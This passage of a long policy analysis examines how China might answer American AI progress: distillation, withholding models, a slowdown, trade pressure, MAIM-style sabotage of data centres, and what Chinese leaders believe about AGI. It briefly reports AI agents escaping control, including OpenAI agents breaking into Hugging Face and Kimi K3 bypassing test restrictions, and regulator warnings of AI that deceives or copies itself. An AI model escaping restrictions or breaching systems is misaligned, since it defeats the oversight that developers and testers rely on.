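Anthropic made a more specific allegation in February 2026, after DeepSeek's reply. According to the America First Policy Institute, Anthropic alleged that at least three of the largest Chinese developers had generated more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. By comparison, DeepSeek trained its small versions of R1 on about 800,000 examples. If most of the 16 million exchanges were useful, they could greatly improve a model's reasoning or coding, but they could not replace the trillions of words it is first trained on.

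Other American accounts are broader. In April 2026 the White House alleged "industrial-scale" distillation campaigns, according to MeriTalk's *Congress Opens Inquiry Into Chinese AI and Data Security Concerns*. The day before, the House Foreign Affairs Committee had approved a bill to deter model theft, according to the House Select Committee on China's *Moolenaar Supports Trump Administration's Actions to Stop China's AI Theft*. The House Homeland Security Committee and its partner committee made the strongest claims in their November report, writing that federal investigations had found major Chinese developers using proxy networks and fraudulent accounts. They concluded that "much of the PRC's apparent progress" rests on capabilities extracted from American models.

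That conclusion is harder to support than the claim that distillation took place on a large scale, which is well supported. Anthropic can count suspicious accounts on its own service, although outsiders cannot check its records. But a count of exchanges doesn't show how much they improved the Chinese models, so distillation's share of China's progress is still unknown. Measuring it would require training the same model with and without the American answers and comparing the results.

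### When following stops working

China can follow the United States only if it has something to copy. If American developers kept their best models for internal use, Chinese companies could not query them and would learn less from American products.

Mythos Preview is an early test of whether withholding a model protects the American lead. Its American developer withheld it from general release, and a Zhipu open-weight model reportedly matched it at building cyber exploits within five months. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology called Zhipu's model the most cyber-capable open-weight model so far, which supports part of the claim but is not a comparison with Mythos Preview. Withholding one model evidently did not protect the American lead in this area for long. The effect of withholding all the best American models is much less clear, because Chinese developers could still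 learn from the others while Mythos Preview was withheld.

Following could also fail if AI took over much of AI research. Let L be the number of months a follower needs to copy an advance, and s the speed of the leader's research compared with today. The follower's gap, measured in months of progress at today's pace, is

gap = s × L

The follower is about seven months behind the leader, as measured at today's speed of research. If AI makes the leader's research five times faster and the follower still matches each advance seven months late, the gap will equal 35 months of progress at today's speed.

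That calculation assumes the follower can keep copying at the same lag. If it had to rely on its own research and moved at twice today's speed while the leader moved at five times, a seven-month gap would grow to 7 + (5 − 2) × 12 = 43 months after a year. The follower's speed would depend heavily on compute, so China's chip shortage would hurt it most in this case.

There are two reasons to expect a less dramatic result. Rendall and colleagues cite analysts who think espionage could make any advantage short-lived, and sceptics who point out that even brilliant ideas must go through procurement and production before they change much. A three-year research lead might therefore take years to become a military one. But a Chinese leader who expects AI-run research to speed up sharply has good reason to doubt that following will be enough, while one who expects ordinary progress has little reason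 to do more.

### China's answer to the calls for a slowdown

Bargaining could limit the American lead if both countries agreed to slow down. In September 2026 Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of SpaceXAI called for moderation in frontier development. Chinese state media rejected the idea within days, according to CNA's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control*. China Daily called it a "coordinated play" to preserve American dominance, and Global Times called Anthropic's proposal a "Cold War playbook". Foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt global governance of AI.

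Much of the criticism was about motives and who would write the rules. China Daily complained that a safety framework without China was "not quite global", which leaves room for one that includes it. But neither the editorials nor Guo offered terms on which China would slow down. A country in second place also has reason to be wary, because a slowdown that binds both sides equally could keep it there.

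Narrower cooperation, such as warning each other about accidents, is easier because neither government has to give up a lead and both countries have had trouble controlling AI agents. In July, escaped OpenAI agents broke into the model repository Hugging Face, which used a Zhipu model to analyse the intrusion. In August, Moonshot's Kimi K3 bypassed the restrictions of a test at the UK AI Security Institute. Chinese rules from May 2026 already require developers to improve their ability to detect and block improper behaviour by agents.

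### What the two governments agreed in 2026

The May summit between Trump and Xi in Beijing led to talks on AI safety protocols, though a Wall Street Journal article carried by To Vima said the agreement also showed how fiercely the two countries were competing. Trump and Xi went further in Washington in late September. The White House fact sheet, quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), announced a channel for incidents and a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" on risks and benefits, with the next exchange by November.

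The Chinese account was similar. Foreign minister Wang Yi said the leaders had agreed to make good use of AI dialogue and jointly prevent misuse, according to The New Indian Express' *Xi-Trump summit advances strategic stability in China-US ties* (2026). Guo called the dialogue an "important pathway" and repeated that the United Nations should have a central role, as Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance* reported. Trump uses "super intelligence" for AI in general because he thinks "artificial" sounds fake, so Beijing's acceptance of the name is not evidence that China's leaders expect superintelligence.

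The Greek outlet InfoCom pointed out that the incident channel was announced without a start date, and that the governments had not specified which incidents would justify using it or what they would share. Trump ruled out a broader bargain. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* quotes him as saying that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes" and that he was "not looking to open it up" to China while America led.

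By 10 November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent was describing a fuller agenda. *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), a report by the Russian state outlet Sputnik, quotes him as saying that the dialogue had been established and that he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release. He said the governments were still setting up the incident channel.

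Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. In the Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), the two sides agreed to draw up an action plan for a relationship of "strategic stability". AI appears there only in Xi's remarks, in which he said the countries should coordinate more closely against its safety risks and ensure it always remains under human control.

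According to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), Bessent told CNBC the leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI, and that AI should not act autonomously in major military actions. Xi's more general phrase about human control could cover this, but Xinhua reported no such agreement. Bessent also said that the United States would restrict sales of advanced AI chips to China.

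| Subject | Who said what | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Dialogue on AI | Both governments announced it in September | Agreed |
| Channel for AI incidents | Both governments announced it in September | Agreed, with the details still open |
| Action plan for strategic stability | Xinhua reported it in November | Agreed on the Chinese account, with no stated AI content |
| Exchange of testing practices | Bessent said he expected it | An American expectation |
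| Humans in military decisions | Bessent said the leaders agreed | Described by the American side |
| Closer coordination on AI safety | Xi called for it in Shenzhen | A Chinese proposal |
| Slower AI development | Trump refused it | Not agreed |

The agreed items concern communication and do not limit training, chips or the release of models, so neither country would have to change its AI plans to comply. The talks are good evidence that Beijing will discuss accidents with Washington, but weak evidence that it would give up an AGI programme in exchange for American restraint. Such a bargain would need inspections, and Trump has shown no interest in slowing down.

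### Obstruction through trade

China has already used a mild form of obstruction. In 2025 it responded to American tariffs with export controls on rare earths, which cut supplies to the United States. It had also banned exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States, then suspended the ban. The suspension was due to expire in late November 2026, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*, and China's commerce ministry was threatening countermeasures against the latest chip rules.

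These measures show that Beijing can retaliate through supply chains, but it used them in trade disputes, not to stop AGI. Alicia Garcia Herrero, an economist at the bank Natixis, told The Straits Times that new rare-earth controls would wreck the trade truce. Shortages also take time to have an effect, because buyers can use their stocks and look for other suppliers. China could therefore more easily use minerals to bargain over chip controls than to halt an American laboratory close to a breakthrough.

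### Deterrence by sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy*, a March 2025 paper by Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt, and Alexandr Wang, then chief executive of the data company Scale AI, describes a more drastic form of obstruction. It is called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. A state that saw a rival making a bid for AI dominance would sabotage the project, and the threat of sabotage would deter the rival from trying.

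The threatened sabotage would escalate in stages. A state might begin with spying, then use insiders or hackers to spoil a training run, then attack a data centre's power or cooling. As a last resort it could bomb the data centre. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang want states to make these steps clear in advance and build large data centres far from cities, so that an attack would kill fewer people.

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *On MAIM and Superintelligence Strategy* that countries facing a rival's superintelligence might consider preventive action, even war, because it could be too late to act if they wait. This supports the claim that sabotage is possible, but deterrence also requires the other side to expect sabotage and hold back.

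A simple calculation shows how demanding that is. Let V be the value of AI dominance, L the loss from a sabotaged project, and q the chance that the rival detects the bid in time and stops it. If the bid would otherwise succeed, making it is worthwhile when

(1 − q) × V > q × L, which is the same as q < V / (V + L)

If the value of a successful bid (V) is 100 and the loss from sabotage (L) is 20, sabotage deters the bid only when its chance of success (q) is above 83 percent. A rival with a 90 percent chance of detecting the project and a 90 percent chance of then stopping it would fall just short, at 81 percent. Nuclear deterrence threatens the destruction of a country, and if L were therefore 10,000, a 1 percent chance of retaliation would be enough. Losing a data centre is a much smaller punishment, so MAIM needs far more reliable detection than nuclear deterrence does. Repeated sabotage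 would help, because a project might have to survive several attacks.

A bid for dominance is hard to detect, as it is with inspections, because it may look like ordinary business and a better algorithm can't be seen in satellite images. A developer can also keep copies of a model elsewhere, so destroying one site might not destroy the system. If Beijing set its threshold for acting too high, it might miss the crucial advance, but a threshold set too low might lead it to attack a company that was only preparing its next product.

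The other main objection is the risk of escalation. A missile strike on an American data centre would be an act of war against a nuclear power, and even a cyberattack on its electricity supply could harm civilians. Washington might retaliate before it knew how far the attack was meant to go. If the sabotage is secret, Rendall and colleagues warn, one side could enter a confrontation without knowing that cyberattacks had already compromised it, and so overestimate its chances.

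The proposal is mainly evidence about American strategic thinking. *America's Superintelligence Project* considers American laboratories vulnerable to Chinese sabotage, but that doesn't establish whether Beijing would accept the risk of war. Beijing would be most tempted to sabotage them if its leaders thought an American system was about to make China's nuclear deterrent useless, and much less tempted if they thought they could catch up within a year.

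### Comparing these responses with a national programme

| Response | Cost to China | Speed | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Following | Low, and companies pay most of it | Months after an American advance | American secrecy or a growing lead |
| Bargaining | Low unless China accepts limits | Months for talks, probably years for inspections | The other side refuses or cheats |
| Withholding minerals | Lost trade and American retaliation | Probably months | The trade truce collapses |
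| Sabotage | Small for a cyberattack, enormous if it leads to war | Fast once prepared | War between nuclear powers |
| National programme | Very high | Probably years | It fails, causes an accident or provokes a faster American effort |

Of the three strategies, following is the easiest to combine with a national programme, because state researchers could use the same papers, American models and rented chips that companies use now. It would also give Beijing time to see whether a programme was necessary.

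China could also bargain while running an AGI programme of its own. An open programme might give Washington a reason to negotiate, because China would have something to trade, but it could also convince Americans that they must race. A secret programme would let Beijing hedge against a failed agreement, but would destroy trust if the Americans discovered it.

Sabotage could delay the Americans while China caught up, but it fits less well with a national programme than it first appears. A programme that gathered China's best chips in a few places would be an easy target for retaliation, and easier to stop than China's scattered companies.

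In 2026 Chinese companies followed American advances, while Beijing held limited talks and threatened trade retaliation. These responses require less commitment than a national AGI programme, and a government unsure how important AGI will be would sensibly try them first, so they are weak evidence that Beijing would never start one. The choice would become harder if American companies withheld their best systems or began to widen their lead through AI-run research, because China would then gain much less from following.

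## What China's leaders appear to expect from AI

Beijing would have a strong reason to start a national AGI programme if its leaders believed both that AGI is near and that the first country to build it will gain decisive power. They could hold either belief without the other. If they expected decisive AGI only in 2060, they would have no reason to hurry. Nor would they see an emergency if they expected AGI in 2028 but thought China could copy it within months. Leaders may also fear that such a system could escape human control, which could push policy in more than one direction.

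### Xi's own remarks

Xi has led at least two Politburo study sessions on AI. According to the official summary of the first, in October 2018, he called AI a strategic technology that was leading a new industrial revolution, and said China had to develop it quickly to win the initiative in global technological competition. He also told officials to study its risks and keep it "safe, reliable and controllable". These remarks, made four years before ChatGPT, were about AI in general, and Xi did not say when he expected it to reach any level of capability.

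At the second session, in April 2025, he called AI's opportunities and risks unprecedented. He invoked the whole-nation system, stressed practical uses, and asked for ways to monitor the technology, warn of risks and respond to emergencies. The official summary did not mention AGI and again gave no timeline.

In early 2026 Xi ranked AI with the steam engine, electricity and the internet at a meeting with ministers and provincial officials, according to the newsletter writer 赵 (Zhao Minglan). The account is second-hand, but the comparison fits Xi's other remarks. Those technologies changed the balance of power over decades, mostly through widespread use. A leader who sees AI this way would expect it to be enormously important without expecting one laboratory's breakthrough to decide the balance of power.

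In February 2026 Xi visited a technology park in Beijing and spoke about concentrating resources. Remarks like this could prepare officials for a national AGI programme. But Chinese leaders have long called for concentrating resources to reduce dependence on foreign chips and software, so Xi would probably talk this way even if he had never considered AGI.

His speech at the World AI Conference in July 2026 put more emphasis on danger. He called for close attention to AI's risks and said that AI must always remain under human control. Most of the wording was old, however. His list of remedies (laws, monitoring, warnings and emergency response) closely matched the one from April 2025, and China had already used the phrase about human control in its Global AI Governance Initiative of 2023.

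Xi also compared AI to a fine horse that should run "both fast and steadily". Two days later, a commentary on *Qiushi*'s website listed the risks as biased algorithms, misuse of data, people seeing only one point of view, and wider gaps in development, all of which are problems of existing AI. The passages of the speech that Party media have repeated contain no forecast of AGI.

### The security minister's six risks

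Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, gave a fuller account of the dangers in the magazine *China Cyberspace* on 13 September 2026. Mint (2026) reported that he called AI the "core engine of a new round of technological revolution" and the main battleground of China's rivalry with the United States. This is close to a belief that AI is decisive, but it does not imply that the first country to develop advanced AI would win permanently.

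Chen's first concern was the Party's hold on power. NDTV Profit's *China Spy Chief Warns Of AI Risks As Anthropic CEO Urges Brakes* quotes his warning that hostile forces could use AI to threaten "political security, institutional security and ideological security", for example by spreading fabricated rumours. The Bulgarian news site Vesti.bg (2026) lists his other five risks as attacks on critical infrastructure, foreign collection of sensitive data, foreign technology controls, challenges to social control, and the use of AI in war.

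All six are about what people, especially foreigners, might do with AI. Thorbecke, in *AI Armageddon looks different from China*, points out that Chen did not mention human extinction. Chen also ignored the American calls for a slowdown, and his examples were existing models, Anthropic's Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber. His remedies were more Party control, stricter supervision and the ability to compete militarily, according to Infobae's *El máximo jefe de espionaje de China advierte de los peligros* (2026).

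A security minister's job is to look for enemies, so his article may understate how much other officials worry about accidents. It is still good evidence of what the security services want the leadership to worry about.

### Three versions of the regulator's framework

The clearest official statements about AI escaping control come from below the top leadership. The Cyberspace Administration oversees an AI safety framework that has appeared every September since 2024. The table combines accounts in Mint and NDTV.

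| Version | Wording on advanced AI | When it applies |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | AI might obtain resources, copy itself, develop self-awareness and compete with humans for control | The future; the regulator "could not rule it out" |
| 2025 | The same could follow a sudden, unexpected leap in intelligence | The future |
| 2026 | AI is increasingly able to carry out tasks for people, interact with the physical world and deceive | The present |

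The 2025 version added the principle of "preventing loss of control". NDTV reports that a later expert commentary on the regulator's website described the principle as a guard against risks to human survival. Chinese regulators had therefore considered something like an intelligence explosion, in which AI improves very rapidly and escapes human control, more than a year before *Qiushi* warned of one.

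These texts are mostly about danger. They give no estimate of when the leap might happen and do not discuss which country would benefit from it. A regulator can also plan for an event it considers unlikely. CNA concludes that Chinese policymakers generally regard AI as powerful but governable through standards, regulation and state oversight.

### *Qiushi* and the "intelligence explosion"

On 16 November 2026, an article in *Qiushi* warned that in an "intelligence explosion", AI could develop goals at odds with human expectations and threaten human survival. *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026) reports that Matt Sheehan, the Carnegie scholar of Chinese AI policy, called this the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative outlet. The Chinese term, 智能爆发, can also mean a looser "intelligence burst", so it may not refer to the specific theory that AI would improve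 itself faster and faster. The article did not call for slower AI development.

Party writers had treated the subject differently a few months earlier. In June, Yang Jianlei (2026) wrote in *Qiushi*'s sister journal *Hongqi Wengao* that AI was a system of statistical modelling, not "digital life", and warned that such myths could lead to strategic misjudgement. In Sinocism's translation, the title of *Qiushi*'s own July commentary meant roughly "let technology always remain a human tool".

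The tone on *Qiushi*'s website changed after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. On 24 July, Zhong Yan (2026) explained there how a capable system could do harm while simply pursuing its goal, and said that more and more people saw loss of control as a real risk. He cited Geoffrey Hinton's estimate of a 10 to 20 percent chance that AI escapes control completely, but also Yann LeCun's view that people are projecting human behaviour onto machines. The only date he gave for AI surpassing people was 2030, from Elon Musk. Zhong blamed the break-in partly on America's market-led approach, which made the incident an argument for Chinese-style governance.

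There are three plausible explanations for the November article.

The leadership may have changed its mind. The editors of *Qiushi*, the Central Committee's journal, would probably not print a warning about human survival if they expected Xi to dislike it. By November, Chinese officials had also seen several real incidents in which AI agents escaped their restrictions.

The article may instead express the view of its author and editors. The idea had been in the regulator's framework since 2025, so its appearance in *Qiushi* shows that it had become respectable in a more senior outlet, but not that policy had changed. A later article in *People's Daily*, published on 1 December, supports this explanation. In it, Zhang Hongshi (2026), the head of a provincial academy of social sciences, set out the official line on "safe and controllable" AI. He listed loss of control beside hallucinations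 and deepfakes, recommended audits and human backup for high-risk systems, and did not mention an intelligence explosion.

*Qiushi*'s next issue printed a speech that Xi had given to the Politburo in November 2025 on governing the internet. HK01 (2026) reported that the AI problems he raised were addiction, deepfakes and data leaks. The speech was a year old and about a different subject, so it is weak evidence of what he thought by December 2026. But if the editors had been preparing readers for a major change in the leadership's beliefs about AI, they might have chosen a different text.

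The third explanation is diplomacy. The article came out three days before Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, where Xi raised human control of AI. It could have been meant to prepare officials for an agreement or to show Washington that Beijing took the subject seriously. But the date is weak evidence of this, because *Qiushi* comes out on a fixed twice-monthly schedule. A Chinese-language theory journal is also an odd way to reach Americans, although foreign analysts read it.

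The explanations overlap, since an approaching summit could give editors a reason to print a view that had been gaining ground for a year. The second fits the evidence best. How far the article should change anyone's estimate depends on how much more likely it was if the leadership's belief had changed. Suppose a reader had put the chance of such a change at 15 percent, and thinks the article was twice as likely if it had happened. The new estimate is

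(0.15 × 2) / (0.15 × 2 + 0.85) = 0.26

or about 26 percent. The routine article in *People's Daily* should lower it a little.

### What advisers and researchers expect

Gao Wen, who directs the Peng Cheng Laboratory in Shenzhen, is the most useful adviser to follow. He lectured the Politburo at its 2018 study session and sits on the national advisory committee for AI strategy. At a forum in Hong Kong in early December 2026, he said that development came first and that fear should not lead to limits on AI progress, according to the Russian news site SIA (2026), citing the *South China Morning Post*. But he made an exception for systems that could exceed their design or change their own goals, a danger he took seriously and that *Qiushi* had described two weeks earlier.

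Zeng Yi, a researcher at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, is more worried. He discussed systems far beyond human ability in an interview published as China Daily's *Superintelligence development* (2026). The Chinese version, in 人民日报 (2026), the *People's Daily*, includes his argument that today's method of training models on human feedback would probably fail to control such systems. He preferred a slightly slower pace with solid safety to a rush that might lead humanity to disaster. In July he told the World Peace Forum in Beijing that the risk of AI causing human extinction "has always existed", the news site Guancha (2026) reported. The Party's newspaper published this view, which shows that it is permitted, but Beijing's rejection of a slowdown in September suggests that it had not prevailed.

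Other senior scientists have warned of nearer dangers from AI capabilities well below AGI. Andrew Yao, a Turing Award winner, and Zhang Ya-Qin of Tsinghua University met foreign colleagues in London in April 2026. 清华大学智能产业研究院's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤* (2026), a notice from Zhang's institute, describes their joint statement that groups with limited skills could master some state-level cyberattack methods within a year.

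Many Chinese scholars doubt that current methods lead to AGI, or that AGI would be decisive. Yang Jianlei wants China to find a more efficient route than the Western "brute force" of adding more chips and electricity. *Reflections on the Continuum Theory of Artificial Intelligence and an Ontological Analysis* (Yang, 2025), a philosophical paper from Fudan University, questions the assumption that narrow AI develops smoothly into general intelligence and then superintelligence. Song-Chun Zhu of BIGAI also doubts that large language models lead to AGI.

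Su Ruolin and Jia Kai (2025), of Shanghai Jiao Tong University, reject the comparison between AI and nuclear weapons. They argue that the two technologies differ in their nature and effects, and that a Cold War picture of two rivals leaves out everyone else. The effort to build the atomic bomb is the usual model for a national AI programme, but if AI has no equivalent of a first successful nuclear test, a country has less to gain from a crash effort.

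Another scholar, Di Dongsheng, expects America's AI bubble to burst. The editor who introduces his essay in Sinification (2026) contrasts the American pursuit of superintelligence with Beijing's preference for specific uses of AI, but calls Xi's faith that AI can fix China's problems "no less messianic".

Some engineers at leading Chinese laboratories told the *Wall Street Journal*, in the article carried by Mint, that an existential threat seemed distant because their models trailed American ones by months or more. Their employers are more ambitious. Tang Jie, a co-founder of Zhipu, told staff in July that the company would spend two years on AI that can improve itself, and Tencent's chief AI scientist has called self-improvement "a very plain idea". jacquesthibs has the impression that Chinese companies have come to believe in AGI but not yet in superintelligence. If that is right, they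 expect AI to match human abilities but don't expect it to far exceed them, which would make coming second seem tolerable.

It is unclear how many of these people the Politburo listens to. Gao's 2018 lecture shows that he had access, but not that he shapes Xi's views now. Brian Tse of the research group Concordia AI told CNA that Chinese and American experts largely agree about the risks and differ in "how risks are framed and prioritised". The difference between the two governments may therefore come more from politics than from scientific advice.

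### Fear could produce restraint or a takeover

A leader who worries about losing control of AI might fear that people will lose control of the machine, or that the Party will lose control of the people who own it. The first danger is the same whoever builds the system, so the natural response is to build it more slowly or not at all. From the Party's point of view, owning the system would remove the second danger.

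Chinese texts often present AI as both a danger and a tool for the state. Fu Xiaoqiang heads the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, a think tank linked to the intelligence services. In November 2026 he wrote on the front page of the Central Party School's newspaper, *Study Times*, that technology was advancing faster than institutions. Hoje Macau's *Segurança Nacional* (2026) reported that his proposed response included stronger central Party leadership over national security, preparation for the worst case, and a national network that would use AI to detect threats.

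The response would also depend on what Beijing expected the Americans to do.

| What the leaders believe | If they expect the Americans to continue | If they expect the Americans to hold back |
|---|---|---|
| AI is important and controllable | Wide use, with companies leading | Much the same |
| AGI is near, decisive and controllable | A national programme | A programme, perhaps in secret, to take the lead |
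| AGI is near and might escape control | A state takeover, or pressure on the American effort | Restraint, if Beijing can check compliance |

The most dangerous case is the bottom row if the Americans continue. If China slowed down alone, it would be exposed to an American accident as well as American power. Leaving the work to private companies would mean trusting several competing founders with a system that the Party considers a threat to its rule. A single state laboratory could tighten security and stop the companies from racing each other. It would also meet most of the tests for a national AGI programme, even if it was set up to contain the technology.

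A *New York Times* opinion article of 23 November 2026 predicted that Beijing would panic about AI and clamp down on its own companies, so Americans need not fear that a US slowdown would give China the lead. *The real reason why US media is freaking out over China’s AI*, in the Global Times, called this fiction and said that China's policy already combined support for innovation with safety. The Global Times is a state tabloid and would probably deny any coming clampdown, so its denial is weak evidence. But the *New York Times* article does not consider that Beijing might restrict private companies in order to give the work to the state.

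The Party's handling of the internet suggests a third course. In the speech that *Qiushi* printed in December, Xi said that a Party which failed the test of the internet could not stay in power for long. Yet the Party left the large internet platforms in private hands, supervised them closely and made them legally responsible for what their users do. Puel (2026), in *La grande peur de Xi face à l’IA*, likewise considers China's AI race inseparable from the need to preserve Party control. If leaders came to fear AI more, they would therefore most likely respond first with licences, inspections and Party oversight. A state takeover becomes more likely if they decide that supervision cannot work, for instance because a system improves itself faster than inspectors can test it.

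### Signs that belief had changed

The strongest textual evidence would be a Politburo readout or a speech by Xi that gave a date for AGI or treated self-improving AI as a matter of national survival. Repetition would matter more than one dramatic phrase. If provincial leaders and ministries began quoting *Qiushi*'s warning in their own instructions, the warning would have become policy.

Actions would be harder to misread than statements. A rule requiring companies to get permission before training a self-improving system would suggest restraint. Zhipu's project is a good test because its leaders have announced the kind of work such a rule would cover. In its May 2026 rules on AI agents, the regulator tells developers to guard against "operational loss of control", but these rules cover how agents behave in use. Chinese laboratory leaders were still talking openly about self-improvement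 in November.

In a state takeover, responsibility for AI might pass from the economic planners at the National Development and Reform Commission to the Central Science and Technology Commission or a security body. Laboratories might stop releasing the weights of their best models, and Beijing might drop its limits on imports of Nvidia chips.

However, in guidance on computing power published on 25 November 2026, *Study Times* said the market should play the decisive role in allocating resources, according to the Hong Kong financial news service etnet (2026). The article noted that the large internet companies were running their advanced chips at full capacity, while many local computing centres had bought chips too weak for the latest models. An order to move the best chips into one project would be clearer evidence than another warning in *Qiushi* that the leaders' beliefs had changed.

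## How China responded to earlier American advances

People who expect American progress to provoke a Chinese AGI programme can cite earlier Chinese efforts that followed an advance, a threat or a ban from abroad. The table lists six.

| Response | Trigger | Delay | Who proposed it | Size and organisation | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons, missiles and satellites, from 1955 | Fear of American attack; the Soviet satellite Sputnik in 1957 | Four months after a Taiwan crisis began; seven months after Sputnik | Party leaders for the bomb, scientists for the satellite | One concentrated effort, under a Party commission from 1962 | Atomic bomb in 1964, satellite in 1970 |
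| 863 Programme, 1986 | US Strategic Defense Initiative, 1983 | Three years | Four scientists, after work by the premier | 10 billion yuan for seven fields | Long-running research funding |
| AI plan, July 2017 | AlphaGo, March 2016; White House reports, late 2016 | 16 months after AlphaGo | Science officials and their advisers | National targets and many small projects | A large AI industry, no central laboratory |
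| Politburo statement, April 2023 | ChatGPT, November 2022 | Five months | Not public | One sentence with no budget; companies did the work | At least 130 language models by mid-2023 |
| Chip effort after October 2022 | US export controls | None, since the main effort began by 2019 | Party leadership | Concentrated and partly secret, with thousands of engineers | Prototype of an advanced chipmaking machine in 2025, still years from production |
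| AI+ plan and 15th Five-Year Plan, 2025–2026 | DeepSeek's R1 in January 2025; newer American models | Seven months from R1 to the AI+ plan | Economic planners and the State Council | Targets and incentives across the economy | Wider use of AI, no central laboratory |

### The bomb and the satellite

China's leaders decided to build an atomic bomb in January 1955, more than nine years after the United States first used one. The Communists could not have started much before 1949, when they took power. Even so, they seem to have been responding more to a threat than to the American demonstration of the bomb. The United States had hinted that it might use nuclear weapons to end the Korean War, and a crisis over Taiwan had begun in September 1954. Chinese geologists had also just found uranium.

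In October 1957 the Soviet Union promised to help China with nuclear weapons, missiles and aircraft. It refused to provide a sample bomb in June 1959 and withdrew its experts the following year. China gave its first bomb the code name 596, after the month of the refusal. The effort became most concentrated after Soviet help had ended, when the Central Special Commission took charge in 1962.

The satellite began as an imitation of a Soviet success, as Kulacki and Lewis describe in *A Place for One's Mat* (2009). In May 1958 Mao Zedong decided that China would have its own Sputnik. He wanted it to weigh two tons, and scoffed at the American satellite as a "chicken egg". This was during the Great Leap Forward, Mao's disastrous attempt to industrialise quickly, and the leaders of the Chinese Academy of Sciences promised a launch by October 1959.

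Chinese scientists had no rocket that could launch a satellite, so in January 1959 Deng Xiaoping, then the Party's general secretary, told them to begin with small research rockets. Their first successful rocket, which they fuelled using a bicycle pump, reached 8 kilometres in February 1960.

The successful flight of a Chinese medium-range missile in June 1964 revived the satellite project. The scientist Zhao Jiuzhang realised that China's missiles could also lead to a satellite launcher, and he wrote to Premier Zhou Enlai. Nie Rongzhen, the general in charge of defence science, was impressed that an American satellite had spotted China's atomic bomb before the test. The special commission put a satellite in the national plan in May 1965. Mao had given an order immediately after the foreign success, but the serious commitment came seven years later, when a Chinese missile had made the goal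 realistic.

Politics disrupted the work despite central control. Zhao lost his posts during the Cultural Revolution and died in 1968, by most accounts by suicide. His replacement removed most of the planned instruments, and the satellite that China launched in April 1970 mainly broadcast a revolutionary song.

These projects are the model for the whole-nation system. In *China's Techno-Warriors*, Feigenbaum (2003) traces this military approach to technology to the years of greatest external threat, 1950 to 1969, and finds that it outlived the threat. In October 2019 the Party's Central Committee called for a "new" whole-nation system to master core technologies, and in September 2022 a commission chaired by Xi approved guidelines for it.

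### Star Wars and the 863 Programme

In March 1983 President Reagan announced the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), which critics called "Star Wars", to research ways of shooting down nuclear missiles. On 3 March 1986 four senior scientists sent Deng, by then China's paramount leader, a proposal for keeping up with strategic technologies abroad. The optics specialist Wang Daheng drafted it. Deng replied two days later that the decision could not wait.

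Kulacki (2017) describes the proposal as a call to respond to SDI, even though China's relations with Washington were generally good. Zhan (2024), in *The U.S. "Star Wars" Program and the Transformation of China's National Defense Strategy*, finds that Beijing at first criticised SDI for extending the arms race into space, but quickly changed its position after the scientists wrote their proposal. The scientists were also thinking about other foreign programmes, and Liu (2019), in *863计划*, mentions Eureka, a European research scheme, and a ten-year Japanese science policy.

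The premier, Zhao Ziyang, had already been preparing something similar since 1983, according to Gewirtz's *The Futurists of Beijing*. That October, Zhao told officials that a "New Technological Revolution" was coming. He took much of this idea from *The Third Wave*, by the American writer Alvin Toffler, who thought poor countries might skip stages of industrial development. Zhao set up research groups and reformed science funding. The four scientists began their letter by referring to the same New Technological Revolution, and Deng's reply put Zhao in charge. Zhao fell from power in 1989, and many historians have quoted an edited version of the reply that leaves out his name.

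The programme that followed was much broader than a response to a space weapon. According to the Shanghai news outlet Kankanews, more than 200 experts worked on it and chose seven fields, including biotechnology, energy and new materials. Nearly a third of the money went to biotechnology and about a quarter to information technology. Zhao listed China's existing research on space weapons among the early priorities, so SDI had some influence, but it probably affected how quickly Deng acted more than whether China would have a large technology programme.

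Liu credits the 863 Programme with laying the foundation for achievements from spacecraft to 5G networks. This credit is generous, because other backers and decades of later work also contributed to these technologies.

### AlphaGo, ChatGPT and the models of 2025–2026

AlphaGo, a program from Google's London laboratory DeepMind, beat the South Korean champion Lee Sedol at the board game Go in March 2016. The investor Kai-Fu Lee later called its victories China's "Sputnik moment" in AI. The White House then published several reports on AI policy, one of which showed that Chinese researchers already published more deep learning papers than Americans did. The reports were probably more useful to Beijing as a template for a national plan than as a warning.

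The State Council followed with its own AI plan in July 2017. The plan set ambitious targets, but according to ChinaTalk's sceptic, its research funding was modest and thinly spread.

After OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, Chinese companies reacted before the leadership did. Baidu showed its chatbot in March 2023, and Alibaba followed in April. The state's first major formal step was a draft regulation for generative AI, which the Cyberspace Administration published on 11 April.

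In the readout of a regular meeting about the economy on 28 April, the Politburo told officials to attach importance to general AI, foster innovation and guard against risks. The statement was the first of its kind, and it is the clearest case of an American product changing what China's leaders talked about. But the Politburo named no agency, sum or deadline, and in July it called only for the "safe development" of AI, without the word "general".

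DeepSeek's R1 gave China's leaders a reason for confidence, because this time the surprising advance came from a Chinese company. Xi met private technology founders, including DeepSeek's Liang Wenfeng, in February 2025, and the AI+ plan followed in August. Trivium China points out that the five-year plan published in March 2026 included AI agents, which had become popular only a few months earlier. Beijing can evidently add a new technique to its plans within months, but it has not responded to any American model by creating a state laboratory to match it.

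### Chips and a secret project in Shenzhen

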